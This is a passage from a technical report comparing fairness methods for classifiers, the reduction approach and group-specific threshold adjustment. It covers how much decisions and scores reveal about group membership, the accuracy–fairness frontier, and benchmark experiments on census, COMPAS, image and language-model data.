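$$\tfrac12\big[(1-s_0)+s_1\big]=\tfrac12\big(1+s_1-s_0\big)$$

and the reverse strategy gives ½(1 + s₀ − s₁). Choosing among the four at random only averages their results.

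Under demographic parity, both groups have the same selection rate, so with two groups of equal size, the best guess of a person's group from their decision is right 50% of the time under either method. If the reduction allows the rates to differ by 10 percentage points, the guess can be right 55% of the time. The four-fifths rule gives less predictable protection because it limits the ratio of the rates rather than the difference. Selection rates of 90% and 72% pass the rule and allow 59% accuracy, while rates of 10% and 5% fail it and allow only 52.5%.

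Balanced accuracy is an average, so it can be close to chance even when a model's decisions reveal the group of a few people. If a bank lends to 1% of group 0 and to nobody in group 1, the best guess of a person's group from the lending decision has a balanced accuracy of 50.5%, but every borrower certainly belongs to group 0.

Extra knowledge about the person can also undo the protection. *A Unified View of Group Fairness Tradeoffs Using Partial Information Decomposition* (Hamman and Dutta, 2024) gives a hiring example in which half of each group is qualified. The employer accepts the qualified candidates from group 1 and the unqualified ones from group 0. Both selection rates are 50%, so the decision alone does not reveal the group. Anyone who later finds out whether a new employee is qualified knows that employee's group with certainty. A postcode, combined with the decision, could also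 reveal information about the group if the rule favoured different groups in different places.

### Equalized odds when base rates differ

Under equalized odds, the selection rates still differ by (TPR − FPR) times the difference in base rates, so the attack bound becomes

$$\tfrac12\big[1+(\text{TPR}-\text{FPR})\,|p_0-p_1|\big]$$

where p₀ and p₁ are the base rates. Suppose both groups have a true positive rate of 0.8 and a false positive rate of 0.2, and the base rates are 0.6 and 0.3. The selection rates are then 0.56 and 0.38. The gap is 0.18, and the observer's guess reaches 59%. That is a modest advantage. If the second group made up 10% of applicants, a refusal would raise the probability that an applicant belongs to it from 10% to 13.5%.

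Aalmoes and colleagues prove that under equalized odds, the accuracy of the guess falls to 50% only if the base rates are equal or the decisions are unrelated to the true outcome, which would make the model useless. In the three datasets for which they report base rates, the rates differed between groups by 5 to 27 percentage points, counting race and sex separately.

The difference between the true and false positive rates cannot exceed 1, so a decision under equalized odds never reveals more about the group than the true outcome would. In the example, an observer who knew the outcome could guess the group with 65% accuracy, which is therefore the upper limit for an observer who sees only the decision. For base-rate gaps of 5 to 27 points, this limit ranges from 52.5% to 63.5%.

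The same limit holds for mutual information. There are two ways to split the information that the decision and the outcome jointly carry about the group:

$$I(A;\hat Y)+I(A;Y\mid\hat Y)=I(A;Y)+I(A;\hat Y\mid Y)$$

A term such as I(A; Y | Ŷ) is the information that Y adds about A for someone who already knows Ŷ. Equalized odds makes the last term zero. What remains is Theorem 5 of Hamman and Dutta:

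$$I(A;\hat Y)=I(A;Y)-I(A;Y\mid\hat Y)$$

With two equally large groups, the outcome in the example carries 0.067 bits about the group and the decision carries 0.024. Someone who had already seen the decision would learn the other 0.043 bits from the outcome. Hamman and Dutta measured these quantities on the Adult census data, where income carries 0.037 bits about sex. They trained a neural network with a penalty for violating equalized odds, and its decisions carried 0.011 bits about sex.

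Under equalized odds, a more accurate model therefore reveals more about group membership. If better features raised the true positive rate to 0.9 and lowered the false positive rate to 0.1, guesses of group membership would be correct 62% of the time instead of 59%. A perfect predictor satisfies equalized odds and reveals as much about the group as the outcome does.

For an observer who already knows the outcome, equalized odds, but not demographic parity, guarantees that the decision reveals nothing more about group membership. Demographic parity permits the hiring example, in which the decision fully reveals the group to that observer.

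### The score and the decision together

Aalmoes and colleagues consider observers who see either a decision or a score, but not observers who see both. To an observer who sees both, the threshold optimizer can reveal more about group membership than the model it adjusts.

Suppose the cutoff for a loan is 0.5 for the first group and 0.4 for the second. An applicant with a score of 0.45 must belong to the second group if they get the loan, and to the first if they are refused. With a single cutoff for everybody, the decision would follow from the score, so an observer who knew the score would learn nothing new from the decision.

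The size of the extra leak follows from the definition of balanced accuracy. Let fₐ(r) be the density of scores in group a. An observer with only the score guesses the group that is more common at that score and is wrong about the other one. Between the two cutoffs, the decision corrects all of these errors, so balanced accuracy rises by

$$\tfrac12\int_{0.4}^{0.5}\min\big(f_0(r),f_1(r)\big)\,dr$$

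If 12% of the first group and 8% of the second have scores in this range, and the first group is more common throughout it, the gain is 4 percentage points. This holds even if the selection rates are exactly equal. Even if an organization keeps its scores secret, anyone who knows an applicant's features and can run the base model can compute the score.

Randomized cutoffs make some of these inferences less certain. In Fairlearn's hospital example with equal true positive rates for men and women, the chance of a "yes" (a predicted return to hospital) differs by sex within a narrow band of scores:

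| Score | Women | Men | Revealing decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.096 to 0.099 | 37% | 0% | "Yes": certainly a woman |
| 0.099 to 0.104 | 37% | Under 0.3% | "Yes": almost certainly a woman |
| 0.104 to 0.110 | 37% | 100% | "No": certainly a woman |

Outside this band, the decision adds nothing to the score.

Under equalized odds, random draws replace some patients' scores, so decisions at all scores carry a signal of group membership, though a weaker one. In the same guide's example by race, a patient with a very high score has a 78% chance of a "yes" if they are Asian, 85% if Hispanic, 95% if Black and 96.5% if white. A "no" at such a score doesn't prove a patient's race, but it is about six times as likely for an Asian patient as for a white one.

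### Repeated decisions on the same case

Under the reduction's randomized classifier, each person has an average vote, the probability that they get a "yes":

$$v(x)=\sum_h Q(h)\,h(x)$$

An observer who submits the same case many times can estimate this number. Demographic parity requires the groups to have the same mean vote but does not otherwise constrain the distribution of votes.

In an extreme case, everyone in group 0 has an average vote of 50%, while half of group 1 always gets a "yes" and the other half never does. Two equally likely classifiers can produce this. Both approve the same half of group 1, but they approve opposite halves of group 0. Each selection rate is 50%, so one decision reveals nothing. With more decisions, the observer can guess group 0 if the answers ever differ and group 1 if they all agree. Members of group 1 always get consistent answers, and members of group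 0 get k identical answers with probability 2^(1−k). The balanced accuracy after k decisions is therefore

$$1-2^{-k}$$

This gives 75% after two decisions, 97% after five and 99.9% after ten.

The attack bound of Aalmoes and colleagues covers only one decision per person. Their Theorem 7.1, which concerns observers who see a score, fits repeated queries better. It states that no attack beats chance if and only if the score is independent of the group. An average vote is a score in this sense, so its whole distribution would have to be the same in both groups to rule out attacks that beat chance, and the reduction does not require this.

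The first lending example shows a less contrived leak. The best lottery there gave high scorers a 40% chance of a loan and everyone else none, so the selection rates were 20% and 10% and one decision allows a guess of 55%. An observer who asks repeatedly soon learns who the high scorers are, since nobody else ever gets a "yes". High scorers make up 50% of group 0 and 25% of group 1, and the balanced accuracy after k decisions is

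$$\tfrac12\big[1+0.25\,(1-0.6^{k})\big]$$

Five decisions give 61.5%, and the limit is 62.5%, the same as for a single decision of the unconstrained base model. At that limit, repeated access cancels the entire reduction in leakage. In practice, the member classifiers often agree about most people, so repetition adds information mainly about those near the cutoffs.

How much a decision reveals about group membership also depends on whether an observer knows which classifier made it. Suppose one classifier approves only group 0, another approves only group 1, and each is equally likely to be used. Everyone then has a 50% chance of approval, so repeated decisions reveal nothing about group membership as long as the draws stay secret. An observer who knows which classifier was used can identify a person's group from a single decision. Fairlearn can pick a different classifier for each person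 in a batch. If a developer instead drew one classifier for a whole day, an observer who knew one applicant's group could use that day's decisions to infer everyone else's.

### When randomized cutoffs leak in the same way

The threshold optimizer has the same weakness only where it randomizes, usually under equalized odds or when the model gives only a few distinct scores. With fixed cutoffs, it gives a repeated case the same answer every time.

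In the lending example with the yes-or-no model, half of the applicants in each group would repay, so equalized odds also equalizes the selection rates, at 40%, and a single decision reveals nothing about group membership. But the rule randomizes only in group 0, where each applicant has a 73.3% or 6.7% chance of approval. Applicants in group 1 always get the same answer, so anyone whose answer ever changes must belong to group 0. After 50 decisions, fewer than 2% of group 0 would still have received the same answer every time, and a guess of group membership based on whether the answer changed would have a balanced accuracy of about 99%.

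In the hospital example with patients grouped by race, about 39 of 50 predictions for a patient with a very high score would be positive if the patient is Asian, and 48 if the patient is white. Telling Black and white patients apart would take many more predictions, because their probabilities differ by less than two percentage points.

This works only if the system looks up the person's sensitive attribute itself and makes a fresh draw each time. A caller who has to supply the attribute, as in Fairlearn's software, learns nothing new.

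A simple defence for either method is therefore to store the first decision and return it whenever the same case comes back. A slightly altered application may still trigger a new random draw, so some developers may prefer to remove the randomness. For a related in-processing method, *Demystifying the Optimal Fair Classifier in Multi-Class Classification* (2026) fixes the Lagrange multipliers at the values found in training and trains one final classifier with them. This classifier can be less accurate or mildly violate the fairness constraint.

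Other procedures convert a finished randomized classifier into a deterministic one that keeps its overall rates. According to *Metric-Fair Classifier Derandomization* (2022), an earlier procedure of this kind typically gives similar people very different decisions. An observer could therefore again approximate the average vote by submitting many near-copies of one application and averaging the answers. The 2022 paper aims for procedures that treat similar people similarly, which make this harder.

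Requiring a deterministic rule can also reduce accuracy. In a small example from *On the Power of Randomization in Fair Classification and Representation* (2024), the best deterministic rule under demographic parity is wrong 50% of the time, while a randomized rule is wrong 37.5% of the time.

### Why constraints on outputs don't limit internal information

The threshold optimizer does not change the base model's scores or hidden-layer activations, so any probe of them has exactly the same accuracy before and after the adjustment. This follows from Hardt and colleagues' definition of a derived predictor.

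The reduction does change the model, but its constraint applies only to decisions. Let H stand for the values in a hidden layer of a network that does not receive A. Each stage of the computation can only lose information about the group, so

$$I(A;\hat Y)\le I(A;H)\le I(A;X)$$

Constraining the decision reduces the information it carries about group membership. This lowers the minimum information the hidden layer must carry about group membership but doesn't change the maximum, which depends on the features.

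A simple construction shows that nothing stricter is possible in general. To any network that satisfies demographic parity, we can add a hidden unit that computes the best available estimate of A and has zero weight in the final layer. Every decision stays the same, but a probe can now read the estimate directly. Training does not favor adding an unused unit like this, but it can favor an estimate of A that affects decisions, because a fair rule without access to A may need to estimate group membership to set the right cutoff.

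Even a model's final score can reveal more about group membership than the decision based on it. If group 0's scores are all 0.49 or 0.51 and group 1's are all 0.01 or 0.99, a cutoff of 0.5 can give both groups the same selection rate, although each score identifies the person's group. *Do Fairness Interventions Come at the Cost of Privacy* (2025) therefore treats attacks on a model's predictions separately from attacks on its embeddings, the internal features it extracts from each person's record.

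Limiting the information about the group in a model's internal values requires a constraint on those values. *An Information Geometric Approach to Fairness With Equalized Odds Constraint* (2025) studies representations that must be independent of the group among people with the same outcome, which means I(A; H | Y) = 0. By the same chain rule as before, such a representation cannot contain more information about the group than the outcome does. In the example with base rates of 0.6 and 0.3, no probe of it, however complex, could exceed a balanced accuracy of 65%.

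### The frontier under equalized odds

*Separation-Utility Pareto Frontier* (Xu, 2026) uses mutual information to describe the best possible trade-off between prediction and equalized odds. It measures a predictor's usefulness by I(Ŷ; Y), the information its output carries about the true outcome, and its violation of equalized odds by I(Ŷ; A | Y), the information its output carries about group membership A once the true outcome is known. The frontier is the greatest usefulness possible at each level of violation.

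Woodworth and colleagues' counterexample, in which A matches the outcome for 95% of people and the feature X for 90%, makes a convenient illustration. For yes-or-no rules, direct calculation gives three points on the frontier:

| Rule for a "yes" | Accuracy | Information about the outcome | Violation | Best guess of the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X = 1 | 90% | 0.53 bits | 0 | 86% |
| X = 1 and A = 1 | 92.5% | 0.66 bits | 0.09 bits | 93% |
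| A = 1 | 95% | 0.71 bits | 0.29 bits | 100% |

The last column gives the balanced accuracy with which an observer can infer group membership from one decision. The first rule satisfies equalized odds perfectly, but the observer still reaches 86% balanced accuracy because the outcome is strongly associated with group membership. An equalized-odds violation of zero therefore does not measure how well a model conceals group membership.

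Xu's Theorem 2.8 shows why the first rule is the best one that satisfies equalized odds. If the features are unrelated to the group among people with the same outcome, as X is here, and every outcome occurs in every group, then no predictor that satisfies equalized odds can carry more information about the outcome than the best predictor based on the features alone. A predictor that carries more must use A and violate equalized odds. The assumption about the features is strong, and without it the conclusion can fail.

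Theorem 2.2 shows that mixing at most two deterministic predictors can get as close as desired to any point on the frontier, and that the frontier is concave. Each further equal reduction in violation therefore lowers usefulness by at least as much as the one before. In the table, moving from the third rule to the second lowers violation by 0.20 bits and usefulness by 0.05 bits. Removing the last 0.09 bits of violation lowers usefulness by another 0.13 bits.

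The mixtures in this theorem reveal which predictor was drawn, so the information they carry about the outcome, and likewise about the group, is the average of what the two predictors carry separately. When the draw is hidden, as it normally is with the reduction, these averages are upper bounds, so the theorem does not describe the reduction's trade-off exactly.

Xu also trained models with a penalty on the violation. On bank marketing records, the last small reductions in violation greatly worsened performance, whereas on Adult and COMPAS performance declined slowly. On CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, several competing methods appeared to satisfy equalized odds almost equally well judged by their yes-or-no decisions, but their predicted probabilities still depended on the group. The cutoff had hidden this dependence, much as in the example with scores of 0.49 and 0.51.

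In *Intrinsic Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoffs under Equalized Odds*, Zhong and Tandon (2024) express the limit in terms of accuracy instead of bits. They give an upper bound on the accuracy of any classifier that violates equalized odds by no more than a given amount. The bound depends on how much the groups differ statistically. It rules out some combinations of accuracy and fairness but does not guarantee that either method can reach the rest.

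## Benchmark experiments on accuracy and fairness

Experiments on real data have produced conflicting results about which method gives the better trade-off between accuracy and fairness. In the first comparison, the reduction did at least as well as the threshold optimizer. In the largest later comparison, group-specific cutoffs on an accurate model did at least as well as the reduction. Much of the difference may come from how researchers set up the comparisons.

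### The 2018 experiments

Agarwal and colleagues tested the reduction on four datasets.

| Dataset | Records | Outcome to predict | Groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult census data | 48,842 | Income above $50,000 | Men and women |
| COMPAS | 7,918 | Reoffending | Black and white defendants |
| Law students | 20,649 | Passing the bar exam | Black and white students |
| Dutch census | 60,420 | Prestigious occupation | Men and women |

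They also ran the experiment on the Adult data with four groups, defined by sex and race. They trained on 75% of the records and measured errors and fairness gaps on the rest. The base learners were logistic regression and gradient-boosted trees, which add up the predictions of many small decision trees. Every method received the sensitive attribute in training and at prediction.

Under both demographic parity and equalized odds, the reduction generally matched or beat the alternatives. The threshold optimizer left disparities that were statistically indistinguishable from zero, but it sometimes had a higher error rate than a reduction model that did the same. On most datasets, nearly all methods could remove much of the disparity with little loss of accuracy. The relative increase in errors was largest on the Dutch data.

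The design may have favoured the reduction. Agarwal and colleagues ran the reduction with allowed fairness violations ranging from 0.1 to 10 percentage points, which gave a curve of trade-offs between accuracy and fairness, but they ran the threshold optimizer only at exact equality. They also fitted the optimizer's cutoffs to the same records they had used to train the base model. If the model overfits, such cutoffs can work poorly on new people.

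Their measure of unfairness is the largest distance between any group's rate and the overall rate, so a 10-point difference between two groups counts as 5 points if the groups are the same size, but as 9 if one makes up a tenth of the population.

### Unequal slack and unequal base models

Cruz and Hardt (2023), in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, argue that two errors distorted earlier comparisons with the threshold optimizer. One is that researchers usually held the threshold optimizer to exact equality between groups, while competing methods left some gap.

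The lending example with the yes-or-no model shows how much this can matter. Exact equalized odds lowered the bank's accuracy from 75% to 70%. If the bank may leave gaps of up to 5 percentage points, it can cancel 18.75% of group 0's approvals and doesn't have to give loans at random to people it had refused. Group 0's true positive rate becomes 65% and its false positive rate 16.25%, compared with 60% and 20% in group 1, and accuracy is 72.2%. A competing method with the same allowance could therefore appear 2.2 points more accurate than the threshold optimizer only because it was allowed those gaps.

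Cruz and Hardt extended the threshold optimizer to any chosen slack r. Each group a gets its own false positive rate xₐ and true positive rate yₐ, which must lie in the convex hull Dₐ of that group's ROC curve:

$$\min_{(x_a,y_a)\in D_a}\ (1-\pi)\,x\,\ell(1,0)+\pi\,(1-y)\,\ell(0,1)\quad\text{subject to}\quad |x_a-x_b|\le r,\ \ |y_a-y_b|\le r \ \text{ for all } a,b$$

Here x and y are the rates in the whole population and π is the overall base rate. This is a linear program, and r = 0 gives the original problem. A little slack can also remove the need for randomization, because the groups no longer have to share a point that lies inside some of their hulls.

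The other error is comparing methods that start from base models of different quality. A fairness method that uses boosted trees may beat a threshold optimizer applied to logistic regression only because boosted trees predict better. Using the same learning algorithm for both lessens the problem but may not remove it, because the exponentiated-gradient reduction combines many trained classifiers, and the combination may predict better than a single model.

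### Unprocessing

Before comparing the scores behind two models, Cruz and Hardt undo any fairness constraint, a step they call unprocessing. They take a finished model and choose the cutoff for each group that gives the highest accuracy, with no limit on the gaps between groups.

The reduction's training weights show why it can work. In the earlier example with two equally large groups, good borrowers in group 0 had a weight of 0.9 and defaulters a weight of 1.1. Suppose the features include the group and the learning algorithm estimates probabilities from the weighted records. An applicant in group 0 whose true probability of repaying is η then gets the score

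$$s=\frac{0.9\,\eta}{0.9\,\eta+1.1\,(1-\eta)}$$

With a cutoff of 0.5, the bank approves members of group 0 only if η is above 55%. In group 1, where the weights are reversed, it approves anyone above 45%. But within each group, the score still ranks people by their true probability of repaying. Someone with an even chance of repaying scores 0.45 in group 0 and 0.55 in group 1. Unprocessing moves the cutoffs to those values, which restores the base model's decisions.

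Suppose model A is 82% accurate and has a largest error-rate gap between groups of 30 points, while model B, trained with the reduction, is 80% accurate and has a gap of 5. Neither is better on both measures. If unprocessing raises B's accuracy only to 81% and leaves A's at 82%, A has the better scores. Cruz and Hardt predicted that in such cases, adjusting A's cutoffs until its gap is also 5 points would give at least B's accuracy. This is certain for ideal scores, but Woodworth and colleagues' counterexample shows that it can fail for others, so the prediction needs testing on real data.

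On census income data, unprocessing moved models trained with the reduction into the range of accuracy and disparity that unconstrained models occupied. Adjusting the cutoffs of unconstrained models moved them into the range of the models trained with the reduction. Cruz and Hardt conclude that scores from the two kinds of model are interchangeable.

The two methods are interchangeable in accuracy and error rates, which are all that this kind of benchmark measures. Models that make identical decisions can still differ in the information they encode about group membership, as the example of the unused hidden unit showed, and a benchmark of decisions cannot detect this difference.

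### Results from 11,000 models

The experiments used five prediction tasks from a US census survey, with 0.6 to 2.3 million records each, and a medical survey (MEPS) with 49,075 records. Race defined the groups, and the criterion was equalized odds. Cruz and Hardt ran each census task once with four racial groups and once with only Black and white people. These ten scenarios and the medical survey made 11 in total.

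The benchmark experiments used boosted trees, random forests, neural networks and logistic regression, with and without five fairness methods: the reduction, its grid-search version, FairGBM (boosted trees with built-in fairness constraints) and two pre-processing methods. Excluding incompatible combinations left 20 pairings, four of them unconstrained. Each pairing was used to train 50 models with randomly chosen settings, for a total of 1,000 models per scenario.

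Cruz and Hardt then unprocessed all 1,000 models on validation data and picked the most accurate, ignoring fairness. They adjusted that model's group cutoffs to slack levels one percentage point apart and compared the results with the 1,000 original models on test data. In every scenario, the adjusted model matched or beat the accuracy of every original model at the same level of disparity, within 95% confidence intervals.

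The most accurate scores came from boosted trees on every census task, but often from boosted trees with a fairness method.

| Task, with four racial groups | Method behind the most accurate scores | Accuracy after unprocessing |
|---|---|---|
| Income | No fairness method | 82.1% |
| Public health insurance | No fairness method | 80.8% |
| Commuting time | Pre-processing to remove correlations with race | 71.3% |
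| Employment | Pre-processing to remove correlations with race | 83.1% |
| Change of address | Grid search | 77.0% |

Fairness methods can therefore still help by producing better scores. Cruz and Hardt suggest that some of them benefit from the extra computation they use in training. Before cutoffs were adjusted, the reduction and FairGBM gave the best trade-offs among the fairness methods, while pre-processing gave poor ones.

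Some scenarios were weak tests. With two racial groups, the most accurate model's gap was below 10 points on four census tasks and below 1 point on two of those, so there was little disparity to correct. On the income task, the gap was 16 points with two groups and 38 with four. The confidence intervals on the medical survey were wide and could hide a modest advantage for another method.

The study also doesn't establish why the reduction performed better in 2018. Cruz and Hardt used a newer and much larger dataset related to Adult, and they left out COMPAS because of known errors in how it was compiled. Unequal slack is one possible explanation. Another is that the 2018 datasets were small, so the base models' scores may have been further from ideal.

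Later experiments have dealt with part of the problem. *Procedural Fairness via Group Counterfactual Explanation* (2026) uses both methods as baselines, gives the threshold optimizer the same type of base model as the unconstrained baseline, and tunes each method separately.

### Training cost

On the income and health insurance tasks, boosted trees took about ten times as long to train with the reduction as without it. Across the other datasets, the reduction and grid search took 10 to 100 times as long. The threshold optimizer took only as long as scoring the validation data, plus usually a few seconds to solve the linear program. FairGBM added little to the training time, so not all in-processing methods are slow to train.

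Cruz and Hardt allotted at least 16 gigabytes of memory to each job, and 64 to those running the reduction or grid search because both methods keep many trained models. The median job took 10 minutes, but a few slow methods, including the reduction, raised the average to 112 minutes.

The difference in computation grows if a developer wants to compare several trade-offs before choosing one. The reduction must run again for each slack level, whereas the threshold optimizer only needs to solve another linear program with the same scores.

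### Access to race and the limit to tables

The adjusted models in Cruz and Hardt's study use race for every decision. The census datasets include race as a feature, but the paper doesn't specify whether every competing model received it when making predictions. If some didn't, part of the advantage of group cutoffs could come from access to race, as Lipton and colleagues' theorem would predict. An organization that isn't allowed to use race in its decisions would need a comparison of the reduction and a post-processing method, both working without race.

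All of this data was tabular. Cruz and Hardt suggest that boosted trees produce nearly ideal scores on such data, and post-processing is provably close to optimal when the scores are nearly ideal. They left images and raw text for future work. *Where to Intervene?* (2026) reports that post-processing again corrected more of the disparity than the reduction did on privacy-protected synthetic tables.

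### When the threshold optimizer widens a gap

Even if the threshold optimizer does well against other methods, it may not help in a particular application. Narla (2026), in *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, applied Fairlearn's version to 21 combinations of dataset and model. The eight evaluations covered criminal justice, income, law school, consumer credit, agricultural loans, healthcare and education, and two of them used the same law school data. Narla did not compare the threshold optimizer with in-processing.

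Under demographic parity, the optimizer narrowed the gap in selection rates in 9 of the 14 combinations where the gap had been above 20 points. The optimizer widened the gap in 3 of the 4 combinations where it had been below 5 points. Counting the law school data only once changes the first result to 6 of 11 or 7 of 12.

All five failures with large initial gaps reversed when Narla changed how the experiment measured the gap or fitted the cutoffs. A failure on the healthcare data, where the initial gap was 9 points, also reversed.

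| Dataset and model | Gap before and after, original design | Change to the design | Gap before and after, changed design |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, logistic regression | 54.5 → 71.4 | Ignore groups under 30 people | 38.5 → 18.7 |
| COMPAS, random forest | 56.8 → 71.4 | Ignore groups under 30 people | 20.2 → 16.3 |
| Census income, logistic regression | 30.1 → 34.8 | Ignore groups under 30 people | 30.1 → 11.4 |
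| Census income, boosted trees | 30.2 → 37.3 | Ignore groups under 30 people | 30.2 → 7.8 |
| Education, random forest | 23.5 → 36.3 | Fit cutoffs on separate data | 23.5 → 0.7 |
| Healthcare, random forest | 8.9 → 25.3 | Fit cutoffs on separate data | 8.6 → 3.7 |

The selection-rate gap is the difference between the highest and lowest selection rates across all groups, however small. The COMPAS test data included seven Asian defendants and one Native American defendant. A group of one person has a selection rate of either 0% or 100%, so it can determine the gap for the whole dataset. Excluding these two groups removed only 8 of the 1,235 test records.

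The random forests failed for a different reason. They classified nearly all of their training records correctly, so their scores on those records were a misleading guide to their performance on new people. Cutoffs that equalized selection rates in training then left large gaps on the test data. Fitting the cutoffs on a separate quarter of the training data fixed this, but the same change made the improvements smaller for logistic regression and boosted trees.

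The evidence that the optimizer harms nearly fair models is weaker. It comes from four combinations on two loan datasets, one of which compares types of business rather than groups of people. The models also predicted default for very few borrowers, which keeps the difference between groups small even when the ratio is large. On the consumer loans, boosted trees predicted default 2.8 times as often for the lowest-income quarter of borrowers as for the highest-income quarter, but the rates differed by only 2.4 percentage points.

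Narla set the optimizer to maximize balanced accuracy, which led it to predict default far more often. For the agricultural loans, the predicted default rate under boosted trees rose from about 2% to between 16% and 19%. The gap rose from 0.9 to 3.1 points, but the ratio between partnerships and corporations moved closer to equality, from 0.65 to 1.04. For the consumer loans, the predicted default rate reached about 40% in every income group, twice the true rate. A lender that acted on these predictions would turn away many good borrowers, though this may be due more to the chosen objective than to the fairness constraint. Narla notes that the study can't separate the two effects. The same limitation applies to the reported accuracy losses of up to 15.9 points.

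Two evaluations used the law school data, one with race as an input to the base model and one without, which allowed an unplanned comparison. With boosted trees, the initial gap was 35.1 points with race and 34.2 without, so removing race made almost no difference.

Narla fixed the random seed of every base model, but Fairlearn 0.13.0 still gave different outputs on otherwise identical runs because the code had not set the optimizer's own seed. After Narla set it in all 22 prediction calls, two full runs gave the same results on every metric. If a benchmark omits this seed, readers can mistake random variation for a difference between methods.

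### Enforcing several criteria at once

In *Fair Classification by Direct Intervention on Operating Characteristics*, Jiang and Dobriban (2025) adjust a trained model to meet demographic parity, equalized odds and predictive parity together, each within 5 percentage points.

The reduction can't handle predictive parity. If q is a target for the share of approved people who repay and δ is the allowed gap, each group must satisfy

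$$\left|\frac{\pi_a y_a}{\pi_a y_a+(1-\pi_a)x_a}-q\right|\le\frac{\delta}{2}$$

where πₐ is the group's base rate. Multiplying by the denominator makes this linear in the two error rates xₐ and yₐ, as long as q is fixed. Jiang and Dobriban therefore solve a linear program for each of a range of values of q and keep the best solution. They then use group cutoffs and some randomization to reach the chosen rates.

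The experiments tested the method on COMPAS with two groups and on the census income data with five groups. The table gives averages over 50 random seeds. An existing post-processing method produced the results for demographic parity alone.

| Criteria imposed | Accuracy, COMPAS | Accuracy, census income | Predictive parity gap, census income |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68% | 79% | 23 points |
| Demographic parity | 67% | 78% | 35 points |
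| All three | 61% | 69% | 7 points |

Imposing demographic parity alone lowered accuracy by one point on each dataset, but it made predictive parity worse. Imposing all three criteria lowered accuracy by 7 and 10 points on the two datasets. Even a rule that used the test data to find the best adjustment reached only 62% and 69% accuracy, so adjusting the same scores better could recover little of the loss.

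Jiang and Dobriban report that their method changes only 6% of decisions on COMPAS and 3% on the income data. These figures count only the random changes to a rule that already has new cutoffs for each group. Accuracy on the income data falls by 10 points from the original model, so at least 10% of decisions there must differ from that model's.

Another experiment on the income data required equal opportunity, predictive parity and equal false omission rates, each within 10 percentage points. The false omission rate is the share of people with a negative decision whose true outcome is positive. Accuracy fell from 78% to 57%. The gap in false positive rates, which this combination doesn't restrict, grew from 9 to 57 points. Adding fairness criteria can therefore make a model much less fair by a measure they don't include.

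### Images, text and language-model scores

Evidence on non-tabular data is thinner, and much of it concerns methods related to the two in this report. *FAIR-SIGHT* (2025) presents a method for adjusting the outputs of a trained image classifier. On the CelebA photographs, it reduced the gap in selection rates from 16.0 to 11.5 points, with an accuracy of 91.8% compared with 91.5% for the base model. Two in-processing methods, neither of them the exponentiated-gradient reduction, left gaps of 13.0 and 12.5 points, with accuracies of 90.8% and 91.1%. This suggests that post-processing can also compete with in-processing on images, but the differences are small.

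*Demystifying the Optimal Fair Classifier in Multi-Class Classification* also tests on CelebA. It derives a reduction and a post-processing method from the same formula for the best fair classifier, and neither needs the sensitive attribute at prediction time. The experiments compare each method only with others of its kind, so they don't rank the two approaches. A further test on two tabular datasets combined the methods by retraining until the fairness gap fell to a set level and then adjusting the outputs. The combination generally performed between the two methods on their own.

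Xian, Wan and Zhao (2025), in *Group Fairness Meets the Black Box*, applied the original reduction to the outputs of language models. They tested Gemma 3, GPT-4o and two sizes of Llama 3.1 on three tabular datasets and two collections of text. They turned each tabular record into a written description and asked the language model to predict both the outcome and the person's group. For census records, for example, they asked whether the person earned more than $50,000, and then what the person's race was, given each possible answer to the first question.

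Xian and colleagues used the language model's probabilities for the possible answers as features for a small classifier. On the Adult data, this gave four features per person instead of the original 97. They trained the classifier using the reduction, another in-processing method, or a post-processing method that does not need the attribute at prediction time. This approach needs no access to the model's internal values, so it also works for commercial models that provide only answer probabilities.

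The fairness methods generally gave better trade-offs than mixing an unconstrained classifier with a constant prediction. The experiments mainly compare feature types and aren't intended to rank the reduction against post-processing. On the Adult data, the post-processing method did best with the language model's answers when there were fewer than 1,000 training examples. With more data, the original features did better than the answers, and the language model's internal embeddings did best with the largest training sets.

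Xian and colleagues also tried leaving out the predictions of group membership, which usually worsened the trade-off, as expected from the theory of group-blind cutoffs. It did not worsen the trade-off on COMPAS, because the language models predicted race poorly. A logistic regression trained on their answers about race and reoffending identified race with a balanced accuracy of only 66%.

Leaving out the group predictions also did no harm on a collection of short biographies, where the task was to identify each person's occupation from 28 options. The occupation scores already contained much of the same information. A logistic regression on those scores alone identified the person's sex with a balanced accuracy of 88%, although the prompt had asked only about occupation.

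## Experiments that read group membership from a trained model

Researchers have measured the information about group membership in a fairness-constrained model by training probes on its internal values or by trying to infer people's groups from its outputs. Under a constraint, the internal values often reveal the group as well as before or better, but the outputs reveal less.

### Hair length as a stand-in for sex

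Lipton and colleagues built a hiring simulation with only two features, which makes the effect of a constraint easy to see. They generated 2,000 job applicants, about half of them women, and used 70% for training and the rest for testing. Work experience averages 11 years for men and 5 for women. Past hiring depended on nothing else:

$$P(\text{hired}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{\,25.5-2.5\,\times\,\text{years}}}$$

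This is close to a fixed cutoff. An applicant's chance of being hired was 50% at 10.2 years of experience, 8% one year below that and 92% one year above. Hair length had no influence on past hiring. Measured on a scale from 0 to 35, hair length averages 17.5 for women and 7.8 for men, and the best guess of a person's sex from hair length alone is right about 77% of the time.

An unconstrained model hires on experience and therefore picks far more men. Lipton and colleagues trained a classifier with an existing in-processing method that uses people's sex during training but not afterwards. Women's selection rate rose to about 105% of men's because the new model favored long hair. It rejected several women with at least 12 years of experience, whom the employer would have hired in the past, because their hair was short, and it hired several long-haired men whose experience alone would not have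 qualified them.

The same thing happened with a much weaker proxy. Lipton and colleagues used records of about 9,000 applicants to a master's programme at a large US university. Men and women had almost the same admission rates, so the researchers added bias by relabelling a quarter of the admitted women as rejected. The remaining features, such as country of origin and field of interest, predicted sex only weakly. A model trained to predict sex from them ranked a random woman as more likely to be female than a random man only 59% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The constrained classifier still used this signal. In the test data, it rejected 43 applicants whom the unconstrained model admitted. Five of them were women, and all five had features more typical of men.

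Neither experiment used the exponentiated-gradient reduction, but the reduction creates the same incentive to use proxies. Anyone can find the proxy in a two-feature model by looking at the weights, while finding it among the thousands of internal values in a deep network requires a probe.

### Probes of constrained image classifiers

Lohaus, Kleindessner and colleagues (*Are Two Heads the Same as One?*, 2022) tested whether deep networks learn to recognize the group when training pushes them towards demographic parity. They used CelebA, a set of 202,599 photographs labeled yes or no for 40 attributes. They took nine of these attributes, such as "smiling", "young" and "male", and formed all 72 ordered pairs of one to predict and another to treat as sensitive. For each pair, they trained ResNet50, a standard image-recognition network, at 12 strengths of the parity constraint.

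The constraint was a regularizer, which is a penalty added to the training loss:

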